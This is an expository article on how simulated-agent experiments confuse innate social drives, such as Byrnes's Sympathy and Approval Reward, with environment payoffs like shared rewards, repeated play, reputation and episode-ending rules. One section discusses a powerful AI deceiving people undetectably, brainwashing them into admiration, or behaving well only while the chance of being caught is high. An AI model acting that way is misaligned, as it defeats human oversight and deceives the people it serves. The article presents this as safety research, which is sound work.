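# Telling innate social drives apart from environment payoffs in simulated agents

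## Innate drives, environment payoffs and how a test confuses them

Researchers who study where helpfulness comes from sometimes build a proposed social instinct into simulated agents and watch what the agents do. The agents are programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated world, often a grid of squares with food, water and a few hazards. The designer writes the instinct as an innate drive, which is a term in an agent's reward function, such as a bonus whenever a neighbour has enough to eat. If agents with the drive share their food, that looks like evidence that the drive produces sharing.

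A simulated agent may share food because its environment rewards sharing rather than because it has an innate social drive. Simulated worlds give agents things for their own benefit, such as food, points or survival, and some worlds give more of these to agents that help others. These environment payoffs reach every agent, with or without a social drive, so selfish agents in such worlds share their food too. The payoff is then a confound, a second cause that varies with or stands in for the cause under test, which makes it impossible to credit the result to either one. Prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits another agent whatever the motive, is easy to count, but finding out what produced it requires a comparison designed to separate the two causes.

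### Reinforcement learning

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. An untrained policy is close to random, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward function is the code that computes the reward, and the programmer can put anything in it.

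Agents learn to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, rather than just the next reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. A reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now at γ = 0.9, and about 90% at γ = 0.99.

The standard mathematical model for several agents is a Markov game. It has a set of states (where everyone stands, who is hungry, where the food lies), a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everyone's actions. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Each agent also has its own reward function, so one can gain while another loses. Because the next state depends on everyone's actions, one agent's responses can make it worthwhile for another to help,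 even if nothing in the program refers to helping.

Let e_A and e_B be the environment payoffs to agent A and its neighbour B. If A is selfish, its reward is e_A. If A has a simple social drive, its reward is e_A + w·e_B, where w is the weight that the designer puts on B's welfare.

### The instincts and the test worlds

Much of the interest in testing instincts this way goes back to Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of a hypothetical future AI that would learn and plan roughly as the human brain does. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place for programmers to intervene in such a system. In his view, humans also have a reward function, which makes eating when hungry good and pain bad, and parts of it concern other people. Byrnes does not want to copy those parts blindly, because human instincts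 include bloodlust and status-seeking, and because they have always worked together with a human body, culture and pace of growing up.

The two most important candidates are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward (Byrnes, *Social drives 1*, 2025) is positive when a friend or an admired person seems to feel pleasure, and negative when that person seems to suffer. Approval Reward (Byrnes, *Social drives 2*, 2025) is the same response in the special case where the other person is thinking about oneself. It makes praise feel good and blame feel bad, and Byrnes traces credit-seeking, norm-following and pride to it. Both drives reverse toward enemies, producing pleasure in their suffering and a desire to pick fights with them. Byrnes would leave these reversed versions out of an AI.

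The genome can build a pain detector for one's own body, but it can't connect one to anyone else's. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a way around this. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and gait trigger a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that amounts to "thinking of another person". A learning circuit comes to predict the signal, so that it also occurs when the other person is only in one's thoughts. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, and whatever feeling the cortex represents in that moment is treated as the other person's. Another circuit turns that feeling into reward. Byrnes is confident about the early steps but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". A gridworld avoids the problem because the program can look up B's food level. A toy experiment can therefore show how a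 drive affects behaviour once an agent has it, but it gives little evidence about whether brains contain one.

The aintelope project set out in 2022 to try such instincts in code. Its founders collected more than 60 candidates and hoped to show that a few of them are enough to shape prosocial behaviour. The *aintelope project update* (2024) describes a simulated savanna, agents with several instincts at once, and experiments on learning speed and alignment, but does not report whether any instinct made agents help. In the undated interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, the project's managing director says the project aims to provide a platform for trying different sets of motives in various environments. He adds that the team has since moved from its own experiments towards a benchmarking toolkit for other researchers.

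Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes a much larger test in a "simbox", a sealed simulated world where whole societies of agents grow up, cooperate and compete without knowing that they live in a simulation. The simplest simbox could be a text role-playing game run by a language model, and later ones might resemble *Minecraft* or a full fantasy world with magic in place of technology. Human judges score how altruistic each agent is in situations where its choice greatly affects others who would have chosen differently. The judges never send their scores back into the simulation, so no agent can learn to please them. At the end, the agent that has won supreme power can either give up its own life to resurrect and empower everyone else, or keep power for good while the others stay dead.

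### When the world itself pays for helping

One small example can carry the argument. Agent A can hand food to agent B. Helping costs A an amount c, gives B a benefit b, and brings A a return p from the world. A's drive weights B's benefit by w. A's total reward from helping is therefore p − c + wb, against zero for doing nothing, and once A has learned its situation well it helps when

p + wb > c.

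With c = 1, b = 3 and w = 0.5, the drive is worth 1.5 to A. We can then compare a world that returns 2 to helpers with one that returns nothing.

| Drive | Return from the world (p) | p + wb | Does A help at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (w = 0.5) | 2 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Off (w = 0) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| On (w = 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Off (w = 0) | 0 | 0 | No |

A researcher who tests agents only in the generous world can overestimate or underestimate the drive's effect. If they run only agents with the drive, they see helping and attribute it to the drive. If they also run the selfish baseline, which is the same agent trained in the same world without the drive, they see no difference and may conclude that the drive does nothing. The two agents behave differently only in the world with p = 0.

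The drive changes A's choice only while p lies between c − wb and c, here −0.5 and 1. Above that range, agents help even without the drive, so an experiment can make a useless drive look effective. Below it, where the environment penalizes helping, agents don't help even with the drive, so a working drive can look useless. At w = 0.2, the drive adds only 0.6, which is too little to make A help when p = 0 but enough when p = 0.5. A negative result therefore applies only to the drive strength and the values of p and c tested.

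In a real simulation, p is seldom a labelled number in the code. It can arrive late and indirectly, for instance through repeated play with the same partner, and then its size depends on the discount factor. A return of 2 that comes k steps after the help is worth 2γᵏ at the moment of choice. With γ = 0.9, a selfish A helps only if the return comes within six steps. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 68 steps. Two laboratories could therefore run identical worlds with different discount factors and disagree about whether selfish agents help.

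Sometimes an environment's design includes a payoff for cooperation. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), by aintelope member Pihlakas, presents a set of gridworld benchmarks. In the benchmark on sharing, an agent gets a cooperation score each time it lets another agent reach the resources. The environment computes this score, along with penalties for hunger, overeating and injury, and logs it for statistical analysis. The framework allows scores to be hidden from the agents, in which case the cooperation score only measures their behavior. If an experimenter adds it to the agents' reward, it becomes a confound, because p is positive by construction and a thoroughly selfish agent will learn to step aside for the points. That is fine for benchmarks that test whether agents can learn to balance several objectives, but an experimenter testing a sympathy drive in the same world would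 have to remove the score from the reward first.

The cost side of the inequality needs the same care. Several of Pihlakas's worlds penalise an agent for eating too much as well as too little, which is biologically realistic. A full agent therefore loses points by eating more, so leaving the food to a neighbour has a negative cost. The agent can look generous even if it has no social drive and gets nothing in return.

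Cannell noticed that the problem also arises if the agents in a simbox develop a religion in which a judge rewards good deeds after death. The agents then have selfish reasons to behave altruistically, and the experimenters cannot tell what their motives are. In terms of the example, p is above zero even though the world returns nothing, because an agent that plans ahead acts on the return it expects. Cannell considers reading the agents' minds, but judges that doing so for every important decision may take too many resources. Cannell prefers to design worlds whose belief systems contain no divine judgement, or whose gods judge by arbitrary rules unrelated to altruism. The final choice between self-sacrifice and power depends on this remedy more than any other part of the plan does, because an agent that expects paradise also expects to gain by giving up its life, even though the sacrifice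 looks like the purest case of p = 0.

### A drive is also a reward

An obvious objection is that the distinction between drive and payoff seems only verbal. The drive adds wb to A's reward, so helping is rewarded whether the agent has the drive or lives in an environment that rewards helping.

The complaint is correct about A's learning algorithm, which receives one number and responds to 1.5 from sympathy exactly as it does to 1.5 from food. *Social drives 1* maintains that reward is a signal inside the brain and never a thing in the environment. Cheese is not a reward, though eating it will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse. On that account, even food produces reward only because the reward function has an entry for it. An agent learns all its behavior, including selfish behavior, through its reward function.

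What separates the two is which facts each term depends on, and what an experimenter can take away. The payoff term depends on A's own food, points or survival. The drive term depends on how B is doing. If B is already full, so that b = 0, the drive term vanishes and the payoff stays. If the designer sets w to zero, the drive vanishes and the world stays exactly as it was, including whatever it returns to helpers. Nobody can do that to a person or a chimpanzee, and it is the main reason to bother with simulated agents at all. (Byrnes keeps the words "innate drive" for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In a simulation the designer's term plays that part.)

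A bonus of +1 for every act of sharing could be classed as an innate drive or an environment payoff, so experimenters need to state explicitly how they classify each reward. The bonus's place in the program doesn't settle which it is, because the agent learns the same behaviour either way. If the experimenter keeps the bonus when building the selfish baseline, it works as an environment payoff and the baseline will share too. If the experimenter removes it along with the drive, it counts as part of the drive, though it is a poor form of sympathy because it rewards sharing even when B gains nothing.

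### What the agent came to want

Suppose that at p = 0, agents with the drive help and agents without it do not. The drive then caused the helping, at least in that world. But the result is compatible with several accounts of what the agents learned to want.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and that now seems good as an end in itself. Usually more than one concept was active, so the drive a designer writes doesn't settle which desire the agent learns. Sympathy Reward is the clearest case. It makes another's suffering unpleasant, and an agent can end the unpleasantness by relieving the suffering or by not noticing it. Byrnes lists looking away first, then seeing the sufferer as less than a person, as an enemy, as unimportant, or as actually doing fine. Byrnes then asks why people ever attend to a suffering friend, and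 proposes that part of the answer is Approval Reward, since people enjoy thinking of themselves as obviously compassionate.

Suppose agent A in a grid world loses reward whenever a hungry agent B is in view. Feeding B reduces A's reward by 1, while walking round a corner doesn't reduce it. If the world has corners, A may well learn to walk round one to avoid seeing B, and the experimenter will record a failed instinct even though the drive worked as coded. In a bare room, A feeds B and the experimenter records a success. Neither result shows that A cares about B's condition when B is out of sight.

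Approval Reward leaves even more room for confusion. *Social drives 2* considers whether somebody who brings a friend good news is motivated by the friend's happiness or by the admiration that will follow. Byrnes prefers the first account but considers the disagreement minor, since both predict more or less the same behaviour. That is reasonable in ordinary life, but less so in a test meant to predict what an agent will do somewhere new. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that an AI that learns from a particular person's approval will probably find "coming across as honest" easier to learn than honesty, because that person's immediate reaction depends on how the AI comes across. Every instance of approval in the AI's experience involved somebody expressing approval, but the AI may not have been truthful each time.

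An environment payoff complicates this further. With the drive on and p = 2, A receives 3.5 for each act of helping, more than half of it from the environment. A may have learned to care about B, about the food that follows, or about some cue that accompanied both, which is the problem of learned shortcuts. Byrnes adds that in brains a desire persists only as long as it keeps predicting reward. So if the payoff stops while the agent is still learning, its desires may change during the test meant to reveal them.

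### Whether good conduct survives a gap in power

The distinction between innate drives and environment payoffs matters because agents can act in worlds unlike those they were trained in. Byrnes worries about an AI that ends up far more powerful than the people around it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a pessimist and an optimist arguing over whether decent behaviour depends on a slim chance of getting caught.

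The pessimist starts from Byrnes's account of his own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, and this deters him because being found out is at least faintly plausible. A vastly more capable AI could devise deceptions that it could hardly imagine anyone discovering, and then nothing would hold it back. Worse, an AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only in groups whose members have comparable power and can shame one another.

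The optimist grants that some of the desires that grow out of Approval Reward work this way, but not all, because people also take pride in their virtues. They can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and real exposure, because people lose their good sense in isolation and when they hold unchecked power. The optimist offers the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for some thirty years and, in the optimist's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that if humans do need such grounding, the need may depend on a setting that designers could adjust. The optimist's best point comes from reexamining the honesty example. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other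 person would hardly mind, but is barely troubled by disagreeing in public with somebody who will think less of him for it. Pride in being honest and correct predicts both reactions, and fear of disapproval predicts neither.

Both voices could agree that a ruthless AI which merely fears getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Byrnes takes a position between the two, concluding that some motives do hold up under extreme differences in power, but that they arise only in a certain kind of set-up.

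Supervision can be a confound in the running example. If a refusal to help is detected with probability q and then penalized by F, helping avoids an expected loss of qF. This is worth as much as a return of the same size, so p = qF. A one-in-ten chance of losing 20 gives p = 2, the generous world of the table, where the selfish and sympathetic agents behave alike. As A grows more powerful, q falls, and once it drops below one in twenty, the selfish agent stops helping. Someone who had watched the two agents only under supervision would have seen no sign that this would happen.

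Setting the penalty to zero deals with that case, but not with the pessimist's objection, which is about the drive itself. An approval drive might lead an agent to give real help, at a loss to itself and with no reward from the environment, but only when somebody is watching. Such an agent would pass the test at p = 0 with an audience present, so the experimenter also has to remove the audience and then wait. *Social drives 2* holds that people feel some pull towards following norms even when nobody will ever find out, at least in the short term, because the situation still resembles earlier ones in which they got caught. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider cannot get out does not end the anxiety at once. An agent that keeps sharing for a while after its last observer leaves may be doing so for the same reason, so the unobserved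 period has to be long enough for an old habit to wear off.

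## How an environment can pay selfish agents to help

Six common features of simulated worlds can each raise the return p above the cost c for an agent indifferent to others: shared rewards, by-products, repeated play, punishment and reputation, partners worth keeping alive, and rules about when an episode ends. Each affects behaviour differently, and removing each requires a different change to the world.

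### Shared rewards

Programmers who want agents to work as a team often give every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards. In the running example, A gives up 1 to give B a benefit of 3, which raises the total, and therefore A's own reward, by 2. If each agent receives the average instead, A's reward still rises, but only by 1 in a pair and by 2/n in a team of n.

A then feeds whichever teammate benefits most, including one that can never return the help, until the last step of the game. A sympathetic agent with w = 1 would behave identically because its reward is also e_A + e_B, so an observer of that world could not tell the two agents apart. To avoid this, experimenters should reward each agent only for its own food and safety. They should also look for smaller shared rewards, such as a bonus for everyone if the group survives the night.

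Even a partial payment of this kind changes what selfish agents do. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) trained selfish agents on a hunting game called Wolfpack. The agents made fewer captures alone as the benefit of hunting as a group rose.

### By-products

An agent can also help by accident while looking after itself. If A kills a predator that threatens both agents, B is safer, but A would have done the same with B absent. A loses nothing by helping, so the cost c in the inequality is zero or negative. Accidental help is recognizable because it doesn't depend on B's needs. A attacks the predator whether B is in danger or far away. The designer can prevent this by separating the two benefits, for instance with predators that attack only B.

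Restraint can be a by-product too. In Gathering, the other game that Leibo and colleagues used, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing in itself. When apples were plentiful, the agents learned to leave each other alone, and a visitor might have called them peaceful. When apples were scarce, they learned to fire, because each could then collect what was left by itself. (Commons Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only where some remain, gives selfish agents a different reason for restraint.)

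Agents with larger neural networks fired more often in Gathering at every level of scarcity, but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Network size can therefore make a selfish agent look more or less social, depending on the game. If an experimenter gives the agent with the social drive a larger network than the selfish baseline, the comparison can't separate the effect of the drive from the effect of network size.

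### Repeated play

When two agents meet repeatedly, one can gain by helping the other now because the other will help it later. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

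Suppose that B cooperates until A defects once, and then defects forever. This strategy is called grim trigger. If A always cooperates, it collects R + γR + γ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). If A defects now, it gets T once, and after that it can do no better than P in every round. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

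γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. At γ = 1/2, cooperating and betraying are both worth 6. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and betraying is worth 14. At γ = 0.25, an impatient A gets 4 from cooperating and about 5.3 from betraying, so it betrays.

The helping example fits the same formula if both agents can help in every round. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the threshold becomes c/b, or 1/3. By refusing, A saves c now but loses b − c in every later round, so the return on helping is p = γ(b − c)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, p is 18 and c is 1, so p is far above the range in which the sympathy drive can change A's choice.

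A selfish agent in this position helps its regular partner, stops if the partner refuses, and ignores strangers it will never meet again. If it knows which round is the last, it has no reason to help in that round, so it has no reason to help in the round before either, and so on back to the start. Ending the game at random avoids this, but it also discounts future rewards further. With γ = 0.99 and an even chance that the game stops after each round, the effective discount factor is 0.495, just too low to sustain helping in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

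The experimenter can remove the incentive to help by giving A a new partner for every encounter, with no record of earlier encounters. Setting the discount factor γ to zero would also work, but it changes the agent as well as the incentive, because an agent that ignores future rewards won't walk ten steps to fetch its own food either.

### When learning leads selfish agents to cooperate

The threshold shows when cooperation benefits an agent, but a learning agent still has to discover cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when self-interested learners can sustain cooperation because they value future rewards. They studied two learning methods. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation, and corrects an entry whenever it tries that action. It usually takes the action with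 the highest entry but sometimes explores at random. Actor–critic learning stores the policy separately from the reward estimates.

Geng and colleagues proved that a set of strategies is stable under both methods if every action it prescribes earns the agent strictly more discounted reward than any alternative. Their conditions for several kinds of world are below, with examples that use a cost of 1.

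| World | Cooperative strategy | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | Defect forever after a betrayal (grim trigger) | γ > c/b | b = 3: γ > 1/3 |
| Same partner every round | Cooperate if both did the same thing last round (win-stay, lose-shift) | γ > c/(b − c) | b = 3: γ > 1/2 |
| Changing partners, who see A's reputation with probability q | Help partners in good standing | γq > c/b | b = 3, q = 0.5: γ > 2/3 |
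| A world that any defection degrades, lowering the benefit from b_A to b_B | Cooperate in good times and bad | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | Benefits 3 and 1: γ > 1/2 |
| Groups of k in a world that defection can degrade | Cooperate in good times and bad | k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) | r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2, γ = 0.999: groups of up to 4 |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, if A betrays its partner, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. A therefore gains c now and loses b − c in the next round. In the degradable world, A saves c by defecting and then faces one round with a smaller benefit before cooperation restores the good conditions. In the group version, everyone contributes to a common pot, which is multiplied by r_A in good conditions and r_B in bad conditions and then divided equally, so each member of a larger group has less influence on what happens next.

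Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is missing from the table because it is not stable. An agent whose partner plays it does better by always cooperating if γ exceeds c/b and by always defecting otherwise, so it has a reason to stop copying.

The researchers also ran simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, in which agents that started out always defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift. Chance helped, because each update used a limited sample of experience and the resulting errors could push agents out of mutual defection. In a simpler game, smaller samples led to cooperation sooner.

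### Selfish learners that cooperate

The best-known demonstration is an economics study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program's reward was its own profit. The sellers face a social dilemma, because keeping a price high helps the rival while undercutting the rival takes its customers. If the sellers cooperate, their customers pay more. The programs remembered only the last round's prices, could not communicate, and were not instructed to cooperate.

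They still learned to keep prices high. Their profits averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings, on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's total discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

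The cooperation depended on the programs valuing future profit and having memory. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, and some of that 0.16 may only reflect the coarse list of prices the programs could choose from. Programs without memory also earned little extra profit.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave a proof for a simpler case. A Q-learner that remembers one round plays against a copy of itself, and both use the same table of value estimates. It starts by always defecting, but its initial estimates are too optimistic about cooperation. Defection then yields less than it estimated, so it tries cooperating after mutual defection and ends up at win-stay, lose-shift. The researchers saw the same behaviour in experiments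 that replaced the table with neural networks.

Their result requires γ > (T − R)/(R − P), which for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 is 2/2, or 1. Discount factors are below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift can never support cooperation in that game, although grim trigger can from γ = 1/2 upwards. But learners rarely arrive at grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues never observed it, and explain that a single random experiment would trap both players in a long punishment. An experimenter who checks only the textbook threshold for grim trigger may therefore expect cooperation that selfish learners never reach.

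Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) further clarify the gap between possible and actual cooperation in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. They kept two learners exploring throughout, so the learners never settled, and measured the time spent on each strategy. They predicted that the learners would cooperate most of the time when random errors disrupt win-stay, lose-shift less easily than they disrupt permanent defection. When exploration is rare, this requires γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P), which is 2c/(b − c) in the helping example.

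For c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold is 1/2, rising to about 0.63 if agents explore 10% of the time. For b = 3, the threshold is at least 1, so agents should mostly defect however much they value the future, even though cooperation is stable above γ = 1/2. Across 13,680 combinations of settings, the prediction had accuracy scores of 0.85 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.5 for a rule that always gives the same answer. Grim trigger was again practically absent.

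### Cooperation that nothing pays for

Selfish learners can also cooperate when they would earn more by defecting. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) had some sellers in the pricing market keep one partner throughout training, while others changed partners at random after each episode. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), with an increase in all twenty paired runs.

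In half of the conditions, sellers couldn't see their rival's prices, so they couldn't punish a price cut. Permanent partners still averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the other sellers, though the researchers chose this comparison only after the experiment. Most of these prices were not in the sellers' interest. For permanent partners, at 80% of the points tested, a price cut would have immediately increased the seller's profit without causing the rival to respond.

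One possible explanation is that two learners that always meet learn from the same sequence of prices. When one happens to try a high price, both do well, and both raise their estimates of the value of whatever they were doing. About half of the predictions the researchers derived from this explanation came out in the right direction, so it remains a candidate. Geng and colleagues describe a similar effect in a game played only once. If learners start out optimistic and explore at a rate below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 42% in the running example, they can keep cooperating even though defecting would earn them more throughout.

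Calculating p is therefore not enough to test for a social drive. A selfish agent may help at p = 0 because it has learned badly, and an experimenter who never trained a selfish agent would attribute the help to the drive. Changing partners also reduces this problem. Among simple Q-learners, a one-in-four chance of rematching after each episode lowered prices as much as rematching every time.

The learning method also matters. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a broad class of learners does not collude in such markets. A strategy is dominated if some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do, and these learners almost never choose strategies that repeated elimination of dominated strategies would remove. Cooperation is dominated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so these agents would almost always defect. The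 paper also proves that another standard kind of learner can collude. A selfish baseline therefore has to use the same learning method as the agent with the social drive.

### Punishment and reputation

Punishment, like the supervision described earlier, gives A a selfish reason to help by threatening it with a loss. The punisher may be the injured partner, as in the price wars, or anyone else who can take A's food or drive A away. If the threat is effective, agents comply and nobody has a reason to carry it out, so the logs show steady helping and little or no punishment.

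An experimenter can find a hidden threat by forcing A to refuse once and watching what the others do, as Calvano and colleagues did with their price cut. A hostile reaction may not be punishment, because a seller that simply chooses the most profitable reply to a lower price will also lower its own. Arslan and colleagues estimate that such ordinary replies made up a third to a half of what looked like punishment in the cases where the rival could see the cut. The experimenter can remove the threat by making it impossible for the others to harm A, or by hiding from them who refused.

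Reputation can give A a selfish reason to help, because future partners may learn how it treated others. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which I help you if you help me, from indirect reciprocity, in which I help those who help others. In the version in the table, A gets a bad reputation if it refuses to help, and its next partner notices with probability q and withholds help worth b. The return on helping is therefore p = γqb. With γ = 0.9 and b = 3, A helps if partners see its record half the time (p = 1.35), but not if they see it 30% of the time (p = 0.81).

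To an observer, this looks like kindness to strangers, because A gives up some of its own payoff to help an agent that will never repay it. Giving A a new partner each time prevents repeated play, but it has no effect on this helping unless the experimenter also erases A's record and anything else that would let new partners recognise A.

Simple reputation systems also damage a principled agent's reputation. If every refusal to help lowers A's standing, refusing a known cheat lowers it as much as exploiting an honest partner does. Geng and colleagues examined eight norms under which refusing a cheat can count as justified. When everyone's reputation is visible, all eight can sustain cooperation among selfish learners if γ > c/b.

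### A partner worth keeping alive

A selfish agent can gain from keeping another agent alive, because the other may do a job it can't do or may return help later. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) presents a survival game in which success requires all three agents, a Miner, a Forager and a Warrior. They can trade ore, wood, stone, food and water at any distance, and can revive a dead teammate by walking up to it. A selfish Warrior has good reason to revive the Forager that supplies its food.

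If B is worth v to A at each step, and B will die without help but live indefinitely with it, then rescuing B returns p = γv/(1 − γ) to A, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 this is 9v, so A will give up 1 unit of reward to save B if v is more than about 0.11.

A benefits from B's survival even if B doesn't know who saved it or treats its rescuer no better than others, so hiding identities and erasing records won't stop A from helping. An observer can look for favouritism instead. A should save the only Forager before a second Warrior, and should care less about the Forager once A has a full store of food. Designers can remove the payoff by giving every agent all the skills, or by immediately replacing a dead partner with an equally useful one. They should also check for cases where B competes with A for scarce food, because v is then negative and A gains from B's death.

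### When a partner's death ends the episode

Reinforcement-learning programs divide experience into episodes, which end at a time limit or after some event. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes counting future reward as zero once an episode ends as standard practice. It explains that this makes ending worse than continuing if every step brings positive reward, and better if every step brings negative reward.

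Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how the sign of the reward distorts the behaviour of single agents that learn by imitating an expert. If the reward is always positive, an agent can gain by moving in loops near its goal, because reaching the goal would stop the reward. If the reward is always negative, the agent gains by finishing as early as possible. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks that expose this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states or step into a third that ends the episode. The first task gives +1 per step and the second gives −1, so a program biased towards early endings does well on the second and badly on the first.

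The same reasoning applies to rescue if the episode ends when either of two agents dies. B's death then ends A's rewards just as A's own death would. If A receives a reward of r for each step it is alive and the episode would otherwise continue indefinitely, saving B is worth p = γr/(1 − γ) to A. With r = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.9, nearly ten times the reward A loses by helping.

This is easy to mistake for concern. A will save a useless stranger that cannot return the help, with no audience and no reputation at stake. It keeps doing so even after the experimenter removes shared rewards, changes its partners and erases its record. But A is indifferent to B's welfare. It is rewarded only for B's survival, so it leaves B hungry or injured as long as B is in no danger of dying. If A can see a time limit approaching, it also stops rescuing near the end. With the numbers above, saving B gains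 A more reward than it loses only if at least 11 steps remain.

If living brings negative reward, for example because the environment penalizes hunger and injury and rewards nothing, the incentive reverses and a selfish A does better to let B die. At r = −0.1, saving B gives A a return of −9.9. A sympathy drive worth 1.5 could not offset that loss, so a drive that works would appear to fail.

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) lets designers end an episode either when every agent is dead or when at most one agent or team is left. If agents earn 1 per step alive and the episode runs until all are dead, attacking others brings no significant advantage as long as the safe zone is large enough. If agents are rewarded for kills and the episode stops at the last survivor, they have a strong incentive to kill. If the survival reward were combined with the last-survivor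 rule, the final two enemies would each gain by keeping the other alive.

The simplest remedy is to let the surviving agents continue after one dies. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), the episode continues until all agents have died, and dead agents become invisible and do nothing. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), an agent that dies loses 100 points, waits at the edge for 100 steps and then returns. Under either rule, one agent's death no longer ends the others' chance to earn reward. A may still benefit from keeping B alive because B is useful, and ruling that out requires a separate control.

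### Rich worlds and bare ones

Worlds that resemble real social life tend to contain several of these payoffs at once. Agents that live long and recognise their neighbours can interact repeatedly and build reputations. Agents with different jobs are useful to each other, and agents gain from restraint when resources regrow. *Multi-Agent Craftax* combines trade, specialised roles and revival, and a designer who wants a lively world has good reason to add all three.

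When an environment rewards helping in several ways, removing the payoffs one at a time can mislead even a careful experimenter. Suppose trade, reputation and protection each return 0.6 for an act of help that costs 1, and the returns add up. The total is 1.8, so selfish agents help. Removing any one of the three leaves 1.2, so they keep helping. Each control would suggest that the removed payoff made no difference, although together the payoffs explain all of the helping, so the experimenter has to remove them together.

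Adding more to a world does not always raise p. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In the pricing experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the extra profit fell from 85% with two sellers to 56% with four. But it is much easier to be sure that p is zero in a very simple world. In the food-sharing world of *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), for example, a selfish agent that holds food always does best to eat it.

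However, such worlds may be too bare for social behaviour to develop. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that we can learn little about human cooperation in general from simple games played by simple strategies, because people rarely face exactly the same situation twice and judge one another by motives as well as actions. Their own simulations generate a new game for every interaction, with different choices, costs and benefits. An agent that never meets anyone twice has little reason to learn to tell others apart or to predict what they need. The sympathy that Byrnes describes depends on such learned predictions, and his Approval Reward requires somebody whose opinion the agent can notice. A drive may therefore fail in a bare world because the agent never learned what the drive depends on.

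This objection is much stronger for some payoffs than for others. Shared rewards and episode-ending rules are bookkeeping, so a designer can change them without taking away any social experience. Removing by-product benefits usually requires only moving the food or predators. But repeated play, reputation and useful partners make up much of social experience, so removing them can leave agents with much less of it.

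One compromise is to keep neighbours that live long, look distinct and show how they feel, but to script them so that nothing A does changes what they give it or take from it. B can smile when A shares and scowl when A refuses, as long as neither reaction affects A's food or safety. A selfish agent then has nothing to gain from sharing, while an agent with a social drive can learn plenty from B's reactions. This setup still excludes relationships in which each side's treatment of the other has material consequences. If an instinct needs that kind of relationship to develop, the experimenter will have to let some helping bring material benefits during training and work out afterwards how much of the behaviour those benefits explain.

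## Measuring how much cooperation an environment already rewards

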